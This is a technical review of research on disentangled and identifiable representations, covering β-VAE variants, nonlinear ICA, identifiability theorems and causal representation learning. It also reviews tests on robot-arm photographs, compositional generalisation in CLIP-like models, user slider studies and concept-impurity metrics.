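Even with a good setting, the user cannot tell a good seed from a bad one. Locatello and colleagues mention a 2019 heuristic by Duan and colleagues that selects models by their stability, but still regard the problem as unsolved.

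As the penalties grew stronger, the noisy codes became less correlated, as intended. But researchers normally use the means as the representation, and these generally became *more* correlated, except with DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlation between the means directly. The means can be more correlated than the noisy codes when, for example, two coordinates carry the same faint signal under heavy noise. If the signal has a variance of 0.01 and the noise in each coordinate has a variance of 0.99, the noisy values have a correlation of 0.01, while the means have a correlation of 1.

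Locatello and colleagues also tested the common claim that disentanglement lets later models learn from fewer labelled examples. They trained classifiers to predict the true factors from each representation, then divided the accuracy with 100 examples by the accuracy with 10,000. More disentangled representations did not reliably have higher ratios.

The ratio is an imperfect test, because a useless representation that gives 30% accuracy with either number of examples gets a perfect score of 1. The researchers urge caution because few of their models were well disentangled and they did not test other possible benefits, such as fairness.

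### Hiding the structure that VAEs rely on

If VAEs succeed because the factors in benchmark images happen to have nearly perpendicular effects, small changes to the images should be enough to make them fail. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) tested this prediction in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*. They trained β-VAE repeatedly and kept the most and least disentangled runs. Another network then learned to add a faint pattern to each image that would make the entangled code better for reconstruction and the disentangled code worse, without changing the true factors.

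The table shows MIG on Shapes3D, where a plain autoencoder scored 0.06. The last column is a control with random noise of the same maximum size as the patterns.

| Method | Original images | Altered images | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

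SlowVAE and PCL also use the order of images in a sequence. PCL, the only one of the five that is not a VAE, was unaffected. SlowVAE failed like the other three VAEs, so it apparently relied more on the structure of the images than on their order.

The results on dSprites are less clear. The designed pattern lowered β-VAE's score from 0.23 to 0.07, but random noise alone lowered it to 0.14. FactorVAE scored lower with the noise (0.16) than with the designed pattern (0.20).

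Zietlow and colleagues designed their patterns to make VAEs fail at disentanglement, so the experiment does not show that VAEs would also fail on natural images. They leave open whether real data have the same helpful structure as the benchmarks.

### Conditions that make the factors unique

*Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2024) explains why the VAE's preference is unreliable. An exact formula links the best noise levels for an image to the decoder's derivatives, averaged over the region of codes that the noise covers. Noise that is uncorrelated between coordinates therefore favours perpendicular effects only on average over that region. A higher β widens the noise, so the regions grow and overlap more. On dSprites, disentanglement broadly rose with β when each coordinate had its own noise level, but showed no clear trend when the noise could correlate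 between coordinates.

Allen also disputes what the rotation argument proves. If two sets of axes produce identical data, the choice between them is not a property of the data. Under certain conditions, the data can determine a set of independent components with perpendicular effects, and a VAE can find them. Finding them is a reasonable definition of success for a statistician, but it is less useful to someone who wants a coordinate for size, because the components may not be the factors that person has in mind, just as the best axes in the decoder example were five degrees away from x and y.

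*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) requires factors, by definition, to have perpendicular effects. It proves that the data then determine independent factors up to reordering and rescaling (possibly nonlinear), provided that at most one factor is normally distributed and a further technical condition holds. Two normal factors can be a problem, as the example of position and size shows. If the effects of position and size were perpendicular and equally strong, the effects of a and b would be too.

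The proof extends to dependent factors if every combination of their values is possible. Altitude and temperature qualify, for example, because someone can heat a room on a mountain.

Simon and colleagues tested this with normalizing flows, which are invertible networks, on synthetic data that met their conditions. Across 720 models, flows with and without a penalty on non-perpendicular effects fitted the data equally well, but only those with the penalty came close to recovering the factors. They also gave β-VAE a more flexible noise distribution, which removes the preference for perpendicular effects but keeps the pressure towards independent coordinates, and its DCI disentanglement on Shapes3D fell from 0.53 to 0.18. Independence, which FactorVAE and β-TCVAE reward most directly, is apparently not enough to recover the factors.

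They present their proof as a challenge to the impossibility claim, but the two results are compatible. The theorem concerns arbitrary data, and the new proof assumes the kind of structure Locatello and colleagues said was necessary. Ordinary photographs can easily violate the assumption. For example, a brighter lamp and a paler object both raise the object's pixel values, so their effects overlap instead of being perpendicular.

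## What extra information makes the underlying factors recoverable?

Researchers have identified several kinds of extra information that are enough, in theory, to recover the factors behind the data. One is a second observation in which only some of the factors have changed. For example, a single photograph can't show whether an object is pale or brightly lit. A second photograph taken with the lamp turned down helps separate the two, because the lighting changes while the object's color stays the same.

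Strictly, a model is identifiable if different parameters always produce different data. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives the example of a program that simulates coin tosses by drawing a number from a normal distribution and reporting heads if the number is positive. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads 69% of the time, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4. Even with unlimited tosses, we could learn only the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation.

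This definition is too strict for factors, because the data can't determine their order or their units. Researchers aim for identifiability up to permutation and rescaling. If the decoder is nonlinear, the rescaling can be too. A coordinate may then hold the cube of the size, but it must not mix size with position.

### Linear and curved mixtures

Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers independent signals from weighted sums of them, such as the voices of several speakers from several microphones. Whitening the recordings leaves only an unknown rotation. Suppose two signals s₁ and s₂ are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and someone turns the axes by 45 degrees:

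a = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and b = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

These coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, because b is 0 whenever a is not. This dependence shows that the axes are wrong. If the signals are instead Gaussian (normally distributed), as position and size were in the drawing program, nothing in the data reveals the rotation. ICA can still recover the signals if only one is Gaussian, because the axes of whitened data are at right angles, so only one direction remains once ICA has found the others.

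Images are not weighted sums of their factors, and this argument fails for nonlinear mixtures. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that if the mixing can be any smooth, invertible function, independence does not single out the true factors, whether or not they are Gaussian. They generalised a construction that Darmois published in 1952. For example, given people's heights and weights, one can replace each weight with its percentile among people of the same height. The percentiles have the same distribution at every height, so height and percentile are independent. One could equally keep weight and replace each height with its percentile among people of the same weight. Both pairs are independent and preserve all the information, so independence gives no reason to prefer one pair over the other.

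### How a second environment fixes the axes

The 1999 result assumes all the samples come from one distribution. Suppose instead that a program draws shapes in two environments, A and B. Position z₁ and size z₂ are independent and Gaussian in both environments, but position varies more in B. If a and b mix position and size as before, the covariance of a and b is half the difference between the variances of position and size.

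| | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of position | 1 | 4 |
| Variance of size | 1 | 1 |
| Covariance of a and b | 0 | 1.5 |
| Correlation of a and b | 0 | 0.6 |

With data from A alone, a method can't distinguish a and b from the true factors. In B they are correlated, so a method that requires independence in both environments rejects them. For a rotation by an angle θ, the covariance in B has magnitude 1.5 × |sin 2θ|, which is zero only at multiples of 90 degrees. Those rotations only swap the factors or flip their signs.

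The environments have to change the factors' variances by different amounts. If both variances rose to 4, the cloud of points would still be round, and every rotation would pass the test. Changing only the averages doesn't help, because that moves the cloud without changing its shape.

### Time segments and labels

*Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) turned this principle into a training method for nonlinear mixtures. The method cuts a time series into segments and trains a network to predict which segment each data point came from. The network's last hidden layer is used as the representation.

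With equal amounts of data from each environment, the best possible classifier assigns each picture log-odds of 0.375z₁² − 0.69 in favour of B. Size drops out because its distribution is the same in A and B, and the drawing program drops out because it stretches the densities of both environments by the same factor. The network therefore has to work out z₁² from the pixels, however complicated the program is. For the network to have to compute size as well, the data would need a third environment in which the variance of size changes.

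The theorem covers any number of independent sources if there are more segments than sources and the sources' variances, or similar properties, change in sufficiently different ways. The last layer then contains a linear mixture of one function of each source, such as its square, and ordinary ICA can undo the mixing. The sources' signs are recoverable in principle, but Hyvärinen and Morioka say this may be very difficult in practice.

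In a simulation with 20 sources mixed by a neural network, the method recovered the sources reasonably well, while an autoencoder and earlier ICA methods failed. Recovery improved with more segments and got worse as the mixing network got deeper. Hyvärinen and Morioka also trained the method on magnetic recordings of brain activity from nine resting volunteers. On recordings from separate sessions, a simple classifier used the learned features to tell whether the volunteers were hearing, seeing or feeling a stimulus, or receiving none. It was consistently more accurate with these features than with those from other methods. The features seem useful, but nobody knows the true sources in a brain, so the test can't show that the method found them.

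A related method works even when the sources' distributions don't change. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) describes permutation-contrastive learning (PCL), the method that withstood Zietlow and colleagues' altered images. PCL contrasts real sequences with ones that include a randomly chosen time point. It can separate sources with identical distributions if their dependence over time is, loosely speaking, non-Gaussian enough.

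*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) extended the theory to VAEs. The identifiable VAE (iVAE) replaces the fixed standard normal prior with one that depends on another observed variable, such as a time segment or a class label. For each value of this variable, another network outputs the mean and variance of every factor. The factors must be independent given that value, and different combinations of factor values must produce different images. A model that fits the data perfectly then recovers the factors up to order and a separate rescaling of each, except in special cases such as Gaussian factors when only their means change.

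The theorem also requires many distinct labels. If the mean and variance of each factor can both change, n factors require 2n + 1 labels with sufficiently varied effects. Ten factors would require 21 labels, and the ten digit labels in MNIST would be enough for only four.

On synthetic data with five factors and 40 segments, the iVAE recovered factors whose average correlation with the true ones was above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE, β-VAE and β-TCVAE all failed to find them. Only the iVAE received the segment labels, so the comparison mostly measures how much the labels help. Khemakhem and colleagues claimed that the theorem also covered discrete observations, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof.

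### Pairs of images

Labels are often unavailable, but filming a robot arm produces pairs of images in which some factors have changed and others have not. If only size changes between two images, a correct code changes in one coordinate, while the mixed code changes in both a and b.

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) proved that such pairs can be enough even if nobody knows which factors changed. The proof assumes that the factors are independent and continuous, that the drawing process is smooth and invertible, and that the number of changed factors is known. Under these assumptions, every model that reproduces the distribution of pairs exactly is disentangled.

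The theorem also requires that, for every factor, there are two kinds of pair for which it is the only factor both keep fixed. For example, pairs that share position and size, together with pairs that share position and colour, single out position. If there are ten factors and each pair differs in only one, any two kinds of pair keep at least eight of the same factors fixed, so the theorem as stated doesn't apply. Comparing more than two kinds of pair would presumably still isolate each factor.

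Their training method, Ada-GVAE, modifies β-VAE as follows:

1. Encode both images, which gives two distributions for each coordinate.
2. Measure the KL divergence between the two distributions.
3. Set a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest divergence.
4. Treat every coordinate below the threshold as shared, and replace its two distributions with their average.
5. Decode both images and apply the usual β-VAE loss.

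If the divergences are 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0, the threshold is 1.55, so the first two coordinates are shared. The decoder receives the same information about them for both images, so only the third coordinate can explain the difference.

Locatello and colleagues trained 6,000 models on pairs of images from five datasets, including real photographs of a robot arm, and compared them with 9,000 models trained on single images. Ada-GVAE was consistently better disentangled than the single-image models. It did best when few factors changed between the two images, and the ordinary VAE setting of β = 1 usually worked best. Reconstruction loss could also be used to pick good models without labels, which was not possible for the single-image models.

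However, the researchers created the pairs by choosing the values of known factors. Even the robot photographs came from a dataset in which every factor had a recorded value. In ordinary video, lighting, viewpoint and several objects may all change at once.

### Restrictions on the decoder and on dependencies

Another approach restricts how the factors produce an image, and needs no labels or pairs. In *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) consider images that are sums of separate images, one for each object. The decoder has the same additive form and is trained only to minimise reconstruction error.

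Suppose one pixel's brightness is z₁². In the mixed coordinates, z₁ = (a + b)/√2, so the brightness becomes (a + b)²/2 = a²/2 + ab + b²/2. The term ab depends on both coordinates, so an additive decoder can't reproduce the pixel from a and b. If the brightness were z₁, it would become (a + b)/√2, which is additive, so additivity wouldn't rule out the mixing. The theorem therefore requires the true decoder to be sufficiently nonlinear. It allows the factors to depend on each other, but their possible values must form a connected region.

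In pictures of two balls moving up and down, an additive decoder scored 91.5 out of 100 for matching the true heights, compared with 70.6 for an unrestricted one. The training pictures never showed both balls in the upper half, yet the additive decoder could generate pictures that did. When the balls also moved sideways, the theorem guaranteed only that each ball had its own pair of coordinates, not that horizontal and vertical position were separated within that pair.

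The restriction excludes most everyday scenes. When one ball hides part of another, the image is no longer a sum, and Lachapelle and colleagues left such images out. The proof also fails if two objects look identical, because swapping them leaves the image unchanged.

*Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021) restricts the dependencies between factors instead. If each of two motors moves one joint of a robot arm, each motor affects one coordinate of a correct code. A code that mixes the two joint angles has four connections instead of two, because both motors affect both coordinates. The method trains a VAE together with a model of what affects each coordinate, and penalises the number of connections. Under suitable conditions this recovers the factors up to order and rescaling, and experiments on synthetic data agreed with the theory.

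### Interventions on the factors

Causal representation learning tries to recover the factors and the causal links between them, such as the effect of altitude on temperature. Heating a room on a mountain is an intervention that changes temperature but not altitude. Comparing data from before and after the intervention can separate the two factors and show which one affects the other.

Many theorems require a separate intervention on every factor. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) prove in *Beyond identifiability* that for linear mixtures, the number of interventions can grow with only the logarithm of the number of factors. Each intervention can affect several factors, and nobody needs to know which ones. Three interventions could in principle distinguish eight factors, because each factor could be affected by a different combination of the three, including none of them. Unusually, their guarantees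 also apply to finite data.

### What the proofs leave out

Most of the other theorems assume unlimited data and perfect training. The iVAE proof that training finds the true factors also requires an encoder that can represent the exact distribution of the factors given an image. The encoders in the experiments used independent noise for each coordinate, so they generally can't represent this distribution.

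A model can also learn its training task without finding the underlying factors. Khemakhem and colleagues built a dataset in which a single observed signal was enough to tell the time segments apart. Time-contrastive learning classified the segments accurately but did not unmix the sources, because with limited data the classification did not require unmixing.

The assumptions are hard to check. Someone with unlabelled photographs can't test whether the factors are independent within each class, because that would require knowing the factors. The number of factors is usually unknown too.

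People may not have a name for a factor, even if it is recovered perfectly. If the label is the hospital that took an X-ray, the factors that vary between labels may include scanner settings as well as signs of disease. Hyvärinen and colleagues acknowledge that the components of deep networks are often very difficult to interpret, and suggest that identifiability in nonlinear ICA may be more useful for other purposes, such as preparing features for a classifier.

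### A test with real light

*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tested these methods on a physical system with known factors. A camera films a lamp through two rotating polarising filters. The five factors are the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the filters. An ordinary network trained with labels could recover all five from the images, so the images contained the necessary information.

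One of the methods, by Buchholz and colleagues, uses interventions on each factor. It received 10,000 images from each of six environments. The mean correlation coefficient between true and recovered factors was 0.891 on simulated images of the same system, but only 0.285 on the real images. The causal diagrams it learned from the real images also differed greatly across five training runs. Gamella and colleagues blame noise from the lamp and the camera, because the method assumes that the same factors always produce exactly the same image.

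A second method compares different measurements of the same moment, such as an image and a sensor reading. It failed to separate the two filter angles, even though one of its inputs measured one angle almost perfectly. None of the three methods recovered the factors consistently, and most failed even on simulated data. These failures are more worrying because the system is simple and the methods are meant for much more complicated scenes.

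### Concepts inside large pretrained models

Recent work applies the same theory to language model activations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from paired samples that differ in an unknown number of concepts, such as two versions of a film review that differ in sentiment and length. Under the theorem's assumptions, the method provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and rescaling, including a human concept such as sentiment if the pairs reflect changes in it. This reduces the problem of unnamed factors, but someone has to supply suitable pairs, and the paper stresses that the assumptions may not hold in practice.

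Many guarantees for language models are weaker. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) notes that several earlier results identify only a linear subspace. Such a result might find the plane that contains sentiment and formality without showing which direction represents each concept. The paper proves that individual concepts are recoverable under its own assumptions, including a hierarchy of concepts.

*LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) models how concepts affect one another within a token and across successive tokens, using linear maps to make the computation feasible for large models. The method recovered known structure in synthetic data as large as real language-model activations. It also found interpretable patterns in real activations, but there were no known true factors to compare them with.

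Pairs also help to match concepts between models. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation with a few features from a long learned list. They tried to give two models matching features by making the overall distributions agree, without using information about which activations came from the same input. This failed on real data. They show that in the linear case, this method only makes the covariances agree, which leaves a rotation undetermined.

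Corresponding activations for as little as 1% of the data were enough to align the models when combined with the distribution-matching objective. Volunteers also found it easier to match features across models when the features had high alignment scores than when they were trained without alignment. But two models can share a feature that mixes several factors, so a good match doesn't prove that either model has separated them.

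## Does disentanglement work on natural images and in large models, and what is it good for?

Disentanglement scores require known factors, so most tests on real images use laboratory scenes in which a machine controls every factor, as in Gamella and colleagues' test with the lamp.

### From drawings to photographs

*On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) introduced MPI3D, a dataset of images of a robot arm holding a 3D-printed object inside a closed box. Its 1,036,800 photographs cover every combination of six object colours, six shapes, two sizes, three camera heights, three background colours and 40 positions for each of the arm's two joints. The dataset also includes two computer-rendered versions of the same scenes, one simple and one realistic.

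The researchers trained 270 models with the six methods that Locatello and colleagues had compared. Reconstructions were worst for the photographs and best for the simple drawings. Encoders trained on drawings had much lower disentanglement scores when tested on photographs. *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020) gives FactorVAE scores for the realistic drawings and the photographs. DEAR is weakly supervised, and β-TCVAE is unsupervised.

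| Trained on | Tested on | β-TCVAE | DEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings | Drawings | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Photographs | Photographs | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Drawings | Photographs | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Photographs | Drawings | 0.34 | 0.56 |

Both methods separated the factors about as well in photographs as in drawings. The scores fell only when an encoder received a kind of image it had not been trained on, even though people can hardly tell the realistic drawings from the photographs.

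Using the drawings to choose a method and its settings worked better than reusing the encoder. The method and settings that did best on the simple drawings beat a random choice on photographs 78% of the time, and those that did best on the realistic drawings did so 72% of the time. Locatello and colleagues had found a much smaller advantage when the datasets were unrelated, so it probably helps that the drawings and photographs show the same scene.

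*On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) used a harder scene, in which a robot finger can push a cube around a stage and hide part of the cube. The finger can't pass through the cube or the floor, so the factors are partly correlated. The team trained 1,080 β-VAE models on simulated images and kept 1,809 labelled photographs of the real robot for testing.

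The small network used in earlier studies never captured all seven factors. A larger one, with 16.3 million parameters, usually did, but its codes were highly disentangled only if it had trained on pairs of images that differed in one factor. Of the models trained this way, 29% had a DCI disentanglement score above 0.99. Changing one coordinate in such a model could move the fingertip straight through the cube, which never happened in the training images, so these models had separated the factors despite the correlations.

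Newer methods don't always work well on photographs. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024) reports unsatisfactory results on MPI3D and suggests that camera colour errors and reflections mix the factors. These effects may explain this method's results, but β-TCVAE scores the same on drawings and photographs, which suggests that they don't hurt every method.

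For photographs of people, such as those in CelebA, the evidence for disentanglement is still mostly visual. The same is true of *A Controllable Appearance Representation for Flexible Transfer and Editing* (2025), which applies FactorVAE to images of materials. Without labels, the model learned one coordinate each for lightness, gloss and two directions of lighting, and two for hue. A user can edit a material by changing these coordinates, but the decoder works poorly on object shapes very different from those in its training examples.

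### Solving puzzles with fewer examples

Disentangled codes are supposed to make later learning easier. Van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues tested this in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (2019), using puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing. One to three factors, such as object colour, stay constant along each row, and the solver picks the missing picture from six candidates. They trained 360 unsupervised models on versions of dSprites and 3D Shapes, then trained ten puzzle-solving networks on the codes from each model.

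Early in training, the solvers with more disentangled codes were more accurate. The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores predicted accuracy well, much better than reconstruction error did. Most of the codes allowed good reconstructions, so the early advantage seems to come from how they arranged information rather than how much they contained. By 100,000 training steps, the link with disentanglement had faded and reconstruction error had become the better predictor. Locatello and colleagues repeated the test with Ada-GVAE, which learns from pairs of images, and again found a benefit only with few examples.

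The advantage was clearest in the first 20,000 steps, which used 640,000 new puzzles (32 per step), so "few" is relative here. The result contrasts with Locatello and colleagues' earlier finding that disentanglement did not reliably reduce the number of examples needed to predict single factors. The difference may be that comparing pictures factor by factor depends more on how the code is arranged.

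### Fairer predictions

Suppose a classifier must predict an object's size regardless of its colour. If every coordinate of the code mixes size with colour, changing the colour can change the prediction, even if the two factors are independent in the data. *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* (2019) found that learned codes could cause substantial unfairness of this kind, and that predictions from more disentangled codes were consistently fairer. This correlation seemed to remain after adjusting for accuracy, so higher accuracy doesn't appear to explain it.

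*Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) reports that DCI disentanglement correlated most strongly with fairness and Modularity least strongly, but notes that a different set of models might give a different result. The setting was also easier than most real cases, because the sensitive factor was independent of the target. In the COMPAS data, race correlates with criminal history, so a classifier could still infer information about race from the criminal-history coordinate even if race had a separate coordinate.

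### Coping with changed data

Dittadi and colleagues also tested whether disentanglement helps when test images differ from the predictors' training images. They trained predictors to infer factors such as the cube's position from the codes of images with certain cube colours, then tested them on other colours. When the encoder's training data included the new colours, predictors made smaller errors with more disentangled codes. The correlation was strong for boosted trees and mild for neural networks. A tree splits on one coordinate at a time, so it benefits more when each factor has its own coordinate, while a network can learn to separate factors that are mixed across coordinates.

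Disentanglement helped less when the colours were also new to the encoder, and it made little difference on photographs of the real robot. Adding random noise to the encoder's training images helped significantly in both cases. With noise, the average error in the cube's position on real photographs was below 5% of its range along each axis.

Even the benefit for familiar colours may not be due to disentanglement alone. Among models trained on pairs, those with higher disentanglement scores also reconstructed images better, so their codes may have contained more accurate information.

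### Unseen combinations

Someone who has seen red triangles and blue squares can imagine a blue triangle. We might expect a model that stores shape and colour separately to do the same. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) tested this by leaving combinations out of the training data. In the easiest test on dSprites, they divided each of the five factors into three ranges and left out one of the 243 resulting combinations. In a harder test, they left out every image with a square in the right half, about a sixth of the total. The training data still included squares on the left and other shapes on the right.

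VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs all passed the easy test but failed the harder one, regardless of how disentangled their codes were. In the harder test, the less disentangled models tended to produce a blob in the right place, while the more disentangled ones tended to produce the most similar shape that had appeared there in training. A decoder given the true factors also failed, so even a perfectly disentangled code was not enough.

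Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, found that encoders also fail on unseen combinations. Highly disentangled models encoded them close to familiar combinations. Encoders trained with labels to output the true factors made the same kind of error.

The models' success depended on whether the two factors affected the same part of the image. They could reproduce unseen pairs of floor and wall colours, because each colour fills its own area. They also succeeded on MPI3D when the missing combinations paired an object's shape with a background colour, but failed when the combinations paired its shape with its height. Both tests left out a similar share of the images, so that share doesn't explain the difference. Shape and position together determine which pixels belong to the object, so the model has to learn how they combine.

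Some later work is more optimistic. *Right for the Right Latent Factors* (2022) shows, though only in sample pictures from 3D Shapes, its method reconstructing unseen pairings of object colour and shape, while other models often draw the shape that went with that colour in training. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes the wider literature as mixed, with benefits in specific settings. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still treats factors that interact as the hard case. Disentanglement may help with new combinations, but there is little evidence that it is enough when factors interact.

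### Large pretrained image models

CLIP and similar models are trained without a disentanglement penalty. They turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a user can apply a linear classifier to it for each concept. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) ask what structure these embeddings must have for the classifiers to work on unseen combinations of concepts.

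In an invented example with two-number embeddings, changing a dog to a cat adds (1, 0), and changing grass to snow adds one of two possible shifts.

| Picture | Snow adds (0, 1) | Snow adds (0.8, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Cat on grass | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Cat on snow | (1, 1) | (1.8, 1) |
| Dog on snow (unseen) | (0, 1) | (0.8, 1) |

A classifier trained on the first three pictures learns the boundary with the widest margin. In both columns, it labels a picture a cat if the first number is above 0.5. The unseen dog's first number is 0 in the left column, so the classifier labels it correctly, but 0.8 in the right column, so the classifier labels it a cat. The error occurs because the snow shift on the right is not perpendicular to the cat shift, so snow counts partly as evidence of a cat.

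The theorem covers concepts with two values each and linear classifiers trained by gradient descent. It assumes that, whichever permitted subset of combinations a classifier is trained on, it gets every combination right and gives the same probabilities. One kind of permitted subset consists of a starting combination and one variation for each concept, as in the example. Under these assumptions, each embedding must be a sum of one vector per concept, and the shifts for different concepts must be perpendicular; the converse also holds.

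Requiring identical probabilities is stricter than requiring correct answers. If snow added (0.3, 1), the classifier in the example would still recognise the dog, but with less confidence. Correct answers on new combinations therefore don't always require exactly perpendicular shifts, although the paper's title might suggest that they do.

Uselis and colleagues then measured how closely CLIP, SigLIP (a similar model) and DINO (which learns from images alone) fit this description. They averaged the embeddings for each concept value and checked how well sums of these averages reproduced the original embeddings. Within the part of the embedding that the classifiers used, the sums explained 40% to 60% of the variation, against 12% to 42% for a random baseline. The shifts for different concepts were close to perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with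 0.32 in an untrained network.

Models with more additive embeddings were also more accurate on unseen combinations when the classifiers had trained on 10% of all combinations. This doesn't show that additivity causes better generalisation, because both measures probably rise when a linear classifier can read the concepts easily. The main datasets were dSprites, MPI3D and computer-rendered animals, so the results are weaker evidence about everyday photographs.

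Perpendicular shifts don't have to align with the embedding's coordinates, so a single coordinate can still mix several concepts. To read the concepts separately, someone would need labelled examples to find each concept's direction, as in concept whitening.

Uselis and colleagues cite earlier evidence of linear concept directions in language models, but their theorem doesn't directly apply to these models. It assumes that an item's representation depends only on that item, while a language model's representation of a word also depends on the surrounding text. The theorem also doesn't cover image generators, which have to draw a new combination of concepts instead of classifying it.

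### Can people use a disentangled code?

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) gave people one control, usually a slider, for each part of a code and asked them to turn one image into another. Participants had to reach a set level of overlap with the target and could skip a question after 30 or 45 seconds. The table shows the share of questions that online participants completed, with 15 people per condition. All the codes had five continuous coordinates, and some of the MNIST codes had an extra control for the digit. The curves were graphs of a straight line plus a wave.

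| Code | dSprites | Curves | MNIST digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 15% | 34% | 38% |
| VAE | 51% | 63% | 40% |
| InfoGAN | – | – | 51% |
| β-TCVAE | – | – | 62% |
| β-TCVAE trained with digit labels | – | – | 73% |
| True factors | 75% | 83% | – |

People did best with the true factors but still failed to complete a quarter of the dSprites questions. On MNIST, an ordinary VAE was hardly easier to use than a plain autoencoder. The study excluded MNIST participants who completed none of their seven questions, so the figures for the hardest codes are probably too high.

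β-TCVAE's advantage over the autoencoder may be partly due to its less detailed images, which leave fewer possibilities to search through. But the version trained with digit labels produced more accurate images than β-TCVAE and was still easier to use.

In a smaller study, students described what they were doing and named the coordinates if they could. For the five-coordinate codes, only 20% of the students named any coordinate of the plain autoencoder, while all the students named at least one for β-TCVAE. But they often disagreed on the names. One student called a β-TCVAE coordinate "thickness", another called it "closedness", and others said it changed one digit into another. Names were more consistent for the version trained with labels, which had a separate control for the digit.

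Ross and colleagues also tried a simpler test, in which people looked at example pictures and judged whether one coordinate was low, medium or high. The test did not reliably distinguish good codes from bad ones. On the curves, people who saw groups of examples scored 81% with the plain autoencoder and 65% with the true factors. Participants said they matched pictures by eye without working out what the coordinate meant. Papers on disentanglement often present similar rows of pictures as evidence, but these may not show that people can use the code.

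Longer codes were harder to understand. When the version trained with labels went from five to ten continuous coordinates, the share of questions that online participants completed fell only from 73% to 71%, but the students' average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.6 to 2.4 out of 5. Ross and colleagues suspect that people can't understand a code with 100 coordinates unless only a few of them matter at a time.

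## Which approach keeps one concept to one unit when they are tested side by side?

Ross and colleagues' slider test compared disentangled codes only with one another. The main comparison of disentangled codes with concept whitening and self-explaining networks is *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023). It also includes concept bottleneck models, which predict human-labelled concepts from the input and then predict the answer from those concept values alone.

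### What each unit can predict

Most disentanglement scores are unsuitable for correlated concepts, such as those in labelled bird photographs. The *oracle impurity score* accounts for correlation by comparing the units with the true labels.

The calculation starts with a table called the purity matrix. For each pair of concepts i and j, a small network learns to predict concept j from unit i alone, and its AUC on unseen examples goes in row i, column j. A second matrix does the same with the true label of concept i in place of the unit. For k concepts,

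score = (2/k) × √(sum of the squared differences between the two matrices)

This is twice the typical (root-mean-square) difference per entry. It ranges from 0, when the matrices match, to 1.

Take two independent concepts, "striped" and "winged", with invented AUCs:

| Predictor | Predicting "striped" | Predicting "winged" |
|---|---|---|
| True label "striped" | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| True label "winged" | 0.50 | 1.00 |
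| Striped unit | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Winged unit | 0.55 | 0.90 |

The units differ from the labels by −0.05, 0.20, 0.05 and −0.10. The squares of these differences add up to 0.055, so the score is √0.055, or about 0.23. Most of the score comes from the striped unit's information about wings.

Suppose instead that the concepts are correlated, so that each true label predicts the other with an AUC of 0.70. The striped unit's 0.70 then matches the true labels, but the winged unit's 0.55 is too low, and the score is 0.19. The score penalises missing information as well as extra information.

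Information about a concept can also be spread thinly over several units. To measure this, the *niche impurity score* discards every unit whose correlation with the concept exceeds a threshold, then tests how well a classifier can predict the concept from the remaining units. The score is the AUC averaged over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means the remaining units predict no better than chance. Unlike the oracle score, it does not subtract how well the true labels would predict each concept, so correlated concepts raise it even if every unit is perfect.

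### Information hidden in the decimals

To test the scores, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built two codes for five mildly correlated yes-or-no concepts. In the pure code, each unit had a random value between 0.95 and 1 if its concept was present and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. The impure code used the same ranges but divided each into 16 slots, one for every combination of the other four concepts. A value of 0.967, for example, meant that the unit's concept was present and that the other four were in one particular combination. The two codes become identical when their values are rounded to 0 or 1.

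| Score | Pure code | Impure code |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle impurity (lower is better) | 4.7% | 22.6% |
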